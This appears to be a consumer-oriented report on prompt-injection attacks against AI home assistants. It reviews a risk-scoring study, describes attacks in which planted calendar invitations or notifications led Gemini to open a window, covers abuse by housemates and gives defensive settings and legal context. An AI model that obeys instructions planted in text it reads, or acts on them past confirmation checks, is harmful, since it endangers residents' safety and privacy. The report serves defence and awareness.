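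The measurements support David C's position for actions that could do serious harm. At least one attack succeeded against even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 contest scenarios, and controlling a front door requires a lower failure rate than controlling a music player. Strict limits on lights, songs and ordinary answers would deprive households of useful functions every day, so it makes more sense to rely on training for these and tolerate an occasional failure.

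### What the makers check before a sensitive action

Amazon, Google and Apple use different evidence to confirm that the user wants an action. Amazon relies on spoken codes for larger add-on purchases and some locks. Planting text that supplies a code is harder than planting a "yes", unless the user has already said the code and it remains in the context. For cameras, the known example is the narrower child-profile restriction on Show and Tell.

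Google relies more on asking for confirmation in the conversation, which Yair tested, and on older speakers it left lock makers to handle PINs. The summary of defences it gave Nassi and colleagues does not list the actions it treats as sensitive, but Yair's tests show that opening a window was one of them in 2025.

Apple's HomeView checks for the user's iPhone before it opens private functions such as messages, but not before it controls lights or music. It is unclear from the early descriptions whether it checks before it controls door locks and security cameras.

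The three checks protect against different people. Apple's would be the hardest for a guest to pass, but it does not stop an instruction hidden in a message the owner asks about. In that case, Amazon's voice code would still be an obstacle to a large purchase, but a guest who had overheard the code could use it.

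## Estimates of risk and what a household can do

Whether these checks are strong enough depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Nassi and colleagues estimated both for their 14 scenarios, using a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They concluded that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, and that a combination of defences could reduce all of them to medium or lower.

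### How the scoring works

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack.

| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of powerful AI chips) |
| Expertise | 2 (a bachelor's graduate in computing) | 1 (a doctoral-level AI specialist) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
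| Knowledge of the target | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant's safeguards work inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a routine question) | 2 (a routine question) |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **1.17** |

The scale has five bands, each 0.6 wide. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely". Phishing is the only undefended attack not rated "very likely". The victim has to type in personal details, so it scores 0 for user interaction and averages 2.17, which is "likely".

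Impact has four factors: money, daily operations, safety and privacy. The worst of the four is the overall impact, and a grid combines it with likelihood to give the risk.

| | Opening the window | Switching the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Financial impact | Negligible | Minor |
| Operational impact | Minor | Minor |
| Safety impact | Severe | Moderate |
| Privacy impact | Critical | Negligible |
| **Overall impact** | **Critical** | **Moderate** |
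| Risk without the defences | Critical | High |
| Risk with the defences | Medium | Low |

The window gets its top score because somebody outside could photograph the residents. The danger of a burglar climbing in is rated only "severe", which on its own would have made the risk "very high". The lights have a minor financial cost because a resident who is away might not notice for hours or days that they are on.

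### Problems with the estimate

The 73% does not match the paper's list, which has four critical risks, two very high and four high, or 10 of 14 (71%). The summary table has 15 rows because it gives video streaming two, and 11 of 15 is 73%, so the researchers probably counted that attack twice. They also describe the impact of disinformation as minor in the text but negligible in the table, which lowers its risk from medium to low. Neither error matters much, because the percentage describes a list that the researchers drew up themselves and is not an estimate of how many households will be attacked.

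The boundaries between likelihood categories matter more. The six whole-number scores for undefended attacks total 15, the lowest total that counts as "very likely", and those for defended attacks total 7, the highest that counts as "unlikely". If the undefended total were 14, no scenario would be critical, although the same ten would still be high or very high. If the defended total were 8, the window and five other scenarios would go back up from medium to high, so the claim that defences reduce every risk to medium or lower depends on a single point in one of six rough judgements.

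Averaging also hides obstacles, even though an attacker has to meet every condition at once. An attack that required equipment available only to a government would score 0 for equipment, but if it scored 3 on everything else, it would still average 2.5 and count as "very likely".

The scores that account for defences are the least convincing. Nassi and colleagues match five defences to their five classes of threat. All five apply to attacks that start another agent or app, but only one applies to tool misuse, such as deleting a calendar event. Both classes still get the same six scores, which would mean that the other four defences don't make an attack any harder.

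The likelihood score covers only the planted instruction, while the impact score is based on every later step succeeding for the attacker. An open window leads to a burglary only if a burglar knows the address, is nearby at the right moment and gets in unseen. A fair estimate would include those conditions, and the window would then look less dangerous than a leaked email, which does harm without any further steps.

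No factor covers the calendar's settings either. The researchers argue that most people keep the default, and see this as a reason to expect attacks to succeed. If Calendly is right about the current default, then by the same argument most people have some protection from strangers.

### Does a later attacker need special skills?

According to the estimate, getting past the defences would take an AI specialist with a cluster of chips, inside knowledge and months of work. Yair's notification attack partly tests this estimate, because it got past the defences Google had deployed. Yair worked by trial and error from outside the system, and SafeBreach mentions no special hardware. However, *Fake Context Alignment* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Yair spent months on the work.

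On the researchers' scale, opening a window this way would score 3 for equipment, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target and 0 for preparation. The scores for expertise and user interaction are debatable, since Yair leads a security research team and his victim had to answer an extra question. Scoring both at 2 gives an average of 2.0, or "likely", while scoring both at 1 gives 1.67, or "moderately likely". The risk from the window is then very high or high, compared with medium in the estimate with defences.

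This undermines the assumptions about hardware and inside knowledge but supports the one about time. It tests Google's defences, which may not include all five that the estimate is based on. The months of preparation apply only to whoever finds the method. Somebody copying a published attack could prepare it in a day, which would raise the average back to 2.5 until the maker fixed the problem.

A risk score of this kind therefore goes out of date whenever somebody finds a new method of attack or a maker adds a defence. Gavish (2026), who works on AI security at Google, similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company can solve once and leave behind.

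### What attackers have been seen doing

Google said in 2025 that real-world prompt injection was exceedingly rare, but gave no figures. It has since searched a public archive of the web, whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Gemini sorted the results and people checked them. Most of the initial matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts were mainly pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a site, and efforts to promote a business. A few tried to steal data or delete files, and these were crude.

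Google's count of malicious prompt injection cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could be a rise from a very small number. The archive it searched leaves out most social media and all private inboxes and calendars, the routes used in the attacks on Gemini.

Criminals have started using one of those routes. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. An assistant that summarises the inbox aloud could also process these emails. However, there seems to be no public example outside research of a planted message opening somebody's window.

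Data from home networks can't settle the question. Help Net Security's *Smart TVs can harbor unpatched security flaws and track what you watch* (2026) describes records that the security company Bitdefender collected from about 10.4 million home routers between January and September. Automated scans for open services made up 90.1% of the attack events, and attempts to guess passwords made up 8.7%. A planted invitation would not appear in these records, because it reaches the assistant through Google's servers as ordinary traffic. The figures do show that most of the recorded attacks on homes were automated, untargeted and took little effort.

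### People who already have access

A former partner who still knows the account password can open the app and turn off the heating without prompt injection. This would score 3 on Nassi and colleagues' scale for every factor except knowledge of the target, where needing a password scores 1. The average is 2.67, higher than for any of the attacks in the paper. The method covers only planted instructions, so it leaves out both such cases and misfires.

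*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed et al., 2018) examines abuse of this kind, drawing on accounts from 39 survivors of partner violence and 50 professionals who help them. Much of the abuse it describes needed no technical skill. The abuser owned the device, had set up the account or had forced the victim to reveal a password, and then used the ordinary screens and buttons. Defences against hackers fail here because the system treats the abuser as an authorised user.

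Shared smart speakers also cause problems in households that get along. For *Amazon vs. My Brother* (2020), Huang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 21 households that shared one. Participants often misunderstood what information the speaker would reveal to everyone at home. Someone who links a work calendar may not realise that a flatmate can ask the speaker about it.

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (He et al., 2018) surveyed 425 people about what a spouse, a teenager, a young child, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be allowed to do in a smart home. The answers depended more on the function than on the device. Somebody might let a babysitter play music on a speaker but not order goods through it, so a single setting for the whole speaker cannot match what people want.

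Carers have the least say over a home's assistant. In *Bystanders' Privacy* (2020), Bernd and colleagues interviewed nannies and parents who employ them, and described how the power difference between the two affects nannies' privacy. A nanny may not know what a device records, and may find it hard to ask an employer to switch it off. The same can be true for a guest. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, Gemini is available to everyone in a home as soon as somebody switches the home to it, so one resident's decision changes which assistant visitors and children talk to.

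All these studies predate the assistants built on language models. The new assistants probably make matters worse in one respect, because a loosely worded question can now bring up information from several accounts at once. A curious flatmate no longer has to know which command to use. Several other harms need no skill at all:

- telling a speaker through an open window or a thin wall to switch something on
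- repeating a door PIN that somebody said aloud
- reading other people's requests in the voice history
- adding a false event to a shared family calendar

### Steps, in order of value

A household can limit what the assistant reads and what it can operate, even though it can't retrain the model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into seven stages and argues that an application should be judged on all seven. An application that is open to planted instructions is less dangerous if an attacker cannot remain in its memory, spread to other systems or do serious harm. The steps below are ordered roughly by how much protection they give relative to the inconvenience they cause.

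| Step | What it mainly prevents | What the household gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who can add calendar events | Invitations planted by strangers | Some first invitations have to be accepted by email |
| Disconnect unused services | Planted text coming in, and misuse of forgotten permissions | Almost nothing |
| Put locks and purchases behind a PIN | Serious actions by attackers, guests or mistake | A few seconds each time |
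| Set up child profiles | Unsuitable features, answers and purchases | Some functions while the child is using the assistant |
| Review memory and activity | Planted facts and continuing misuse | Regular effort, and some privacy between residents |

In Google Calendar on a computer, "Add invitations to my calendar" is under Settings, then "Event settings". Google offers "Only if the sender is known", which suits most people, and "When I respond to the invitation in email", which is stricter. Neither removes events already on the calendar.

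The stricter option is worth the trouble for anyone worried about a former partner or someone else they know. Google also treats a contact as unknown if the user has blocked them in another Google product. A user who marked someone as known by mistake can delete that person from "Other contacts" on the Google Contacts website. If unwanted events keep appearing on an Android phone, another app with access to the calendar may be adding them.

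**Connected services.** Gemini's list of connected services is on its website under "Settings & help", then "Connected Apps", which for some users is inside "Personal Intelligence". Users can turn off each app there, including Google Home and Google Workspace, which covers email and the calendar. An attack like the one on the window needs both to be connected. Someone who uses Gemini on the phone only to ask about appointments can disconnect Google Home from it and still control the lights from the Google Home app. These instructions are for the Gemini apps, so a smart speaker may need separate changes.

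Turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting disables connected apps on the web, iPhones and watches, but on Android the Utilities, Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps keep working. To stop Gemini from reading notifications through Utilities, The Hacker News (2026) recommends disconnecting Utilities or turning off the Google app's "Notification read, reply & control" permission. Turning off the permission is less disruptive because Utilities can still set alarms and change phone settings.

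Other companies' AI agents deserve the same caution. In September 2026 Google began letting agents such as Claude and ChatGPT control Google Home devices through MCP, according to AI Central's *Agents At The Door*. The service is in early access for American subscribers to a $20-a-month plan. It bars agents from unlocking doors, but they can list every device in the home, change the thermostat and read the event history. An agent that also browses the web or reads email brings in text from strangers, so a household should connect one only for a definite purpose.

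**Locks and purchases.** The safest choice is to leave voice unlocking off. According to Consumer Reports, the feature was off by default when it launched on Alexa, and owners had to enter their account password and create a PIN to turn it on. Current instructions from the lock makers Solity (2026) and eufy (*How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa*) still require a four-digit PIN to unlock by voice through Alexa. eufy's instructions for Google Assistant also have the user speak a code.

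Schlage advises owners to change the PIN regularly, and it makes sense to also do this after a guest, carer or flatmate leaves. Schlage also allows Alexa routines, which are stored sequences of actions, to unlock the door. An owner should test whether such a routine unlocks the door without requiring the PIN, and delete it if it does.

Google has sometimes been stricter. In a post titled *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell, a Google Nest user, reported that Gemini on a watch refused to open the garage and suggested the Google Home app instead. The user had regularly opened the garage by voice while cycling home and was unhappy to lose this, but the refusal also prevents a planted message from opening the garage through Gemini.

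An Alexa owner can require a spoken code for purchases or turn off voice purchasing altogether. A household that uses the speaker mostly for music and timers loses little by turning it off.

**Children.** Child profiles limit what the assistant can do more reliably than what it might say, as in the Texas case. They work only if the assistant uses the right profile. Parents of young children may prefer a speaker without a camera, in a room where adults can hear it.

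**Memory and activity.** Reviewing the assistant's memory and activity history comes last because it takes effort every time and finds problems only after they have begun. It is still the main way to discover a false fact that the assistant has stored, or a recurring task that nobody set up. Few people do it. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau and colleagues, 2018) found that the 17 smart-speaker users it studied rarely touched the privacy controls. In a shared home, the account holder who reads the history also sees what everyone else asked, so residents should agree on this beforehand to keep it from becoming surveillance.

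### After the assistant does something strange

Most strange behaviour will be a misfire, but the first few minutes matter if it was an attack, and the same steps help in either case.

1. Stop talking to the assistant and mute its microphone. Even a polite "thanks" could set off a delayed trigger.
2. Check doors, windows, heating and cameras in person or in their own apps, not by asking the assistant.
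3. Write down the time, the exact words, who was at home and what was playing. Take a screenshot of the transcript at once, because it may change later.
4. Look through whatever the assistant had just read, including calendar events hidden behind a "Show more" button. Photograph anything suspicious before deleting it.
5. Delete false memories and unfamiliar scheduled tasks, then begin a new conversation so that the old text is no longer in the context.
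6. Check which people, devices and services have access to the account. Remove any that nobody recognises, and change the password.
7. Report the incident to the maker with the time and the screenshots.

The sixth step can be dangerous if the intruder may be an abusive partner. A partner who suddenly loses access will know that somebody has noticed, and may react violently. It is safer to contact a domestic abuse service first, from a device the partner has never used, and to keep the evidence.

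### Who is answerable

Someone who plants an instruction may be breaking laws against unauthorised access to computers, but they would have to be identified first. If the assistant misfires without an attacker, the legal question is what the maker owed the household. The law in this area mostly covers how makers design and support a product, with little on individual failures such as a wrong answer or a window opened by mistake.

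The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes furthest. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including any remote processing by the maker that the product needs to work. This matters for home assistants because their language models usually run on the maker's servers. Most products are in a default category, for which makers certify their own compliance. The law firm CMS gives a connected coffee machine as an example.

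Home assistants are in a stricter category. The list of "important" products, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, puts "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" in class I, along with smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarms. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, an EU regulation that defines the categories covers assistants whose core function includes communicating over the internet and handling requests in natural language. Important products face a stricter assessment because a failure could seriously harm users' health, security or safety, according to a European Parliament summary. Makers of class I products can still do the assessment themselves if they fully follow recognised European standards. Otherwise they need an outside body to do it.

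Makers have had to report vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. The reporting duty covers severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, so a laboratory demonstration does not trigger it. Over time, the reports could give authorities the first systematic record of real attacks on home assistants, though they do not automatically become public. No one has yet tested whether a model's tendency to follow planted text legally counts as a vulnerability.

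British law requires less than EU law. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices. Makers must also publish a way to report security problems and state how long they will provide updates. The Act sets no minimum length for that period, whereas EU law will normally require at least five years. This matters because household electronics often last five to ten years, while security support may end after two to four, as Help Net Security notes. None of the British requirements deals with planted instructions or unwanted actions, so a speaker that meets them all could still follow instructions planted in a calendar entry.

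In the clearest US case about Alexa, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department accused Amazon in May 2023 of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' requests to delete data. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain children's data and stop using it to improve its products. The case shows that a regulator can hold a maker to its promises about deletion, but it gives a family no compensation if Alexa frightens a child or switches on an oven.

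Compensation may become easier to claim in the EU, where countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm and property damage, but not loss of privacy alone. It applies only to products placed on the market after that deadline, so a family whose older speaker let in a burglar would have to claim under the previous rules.
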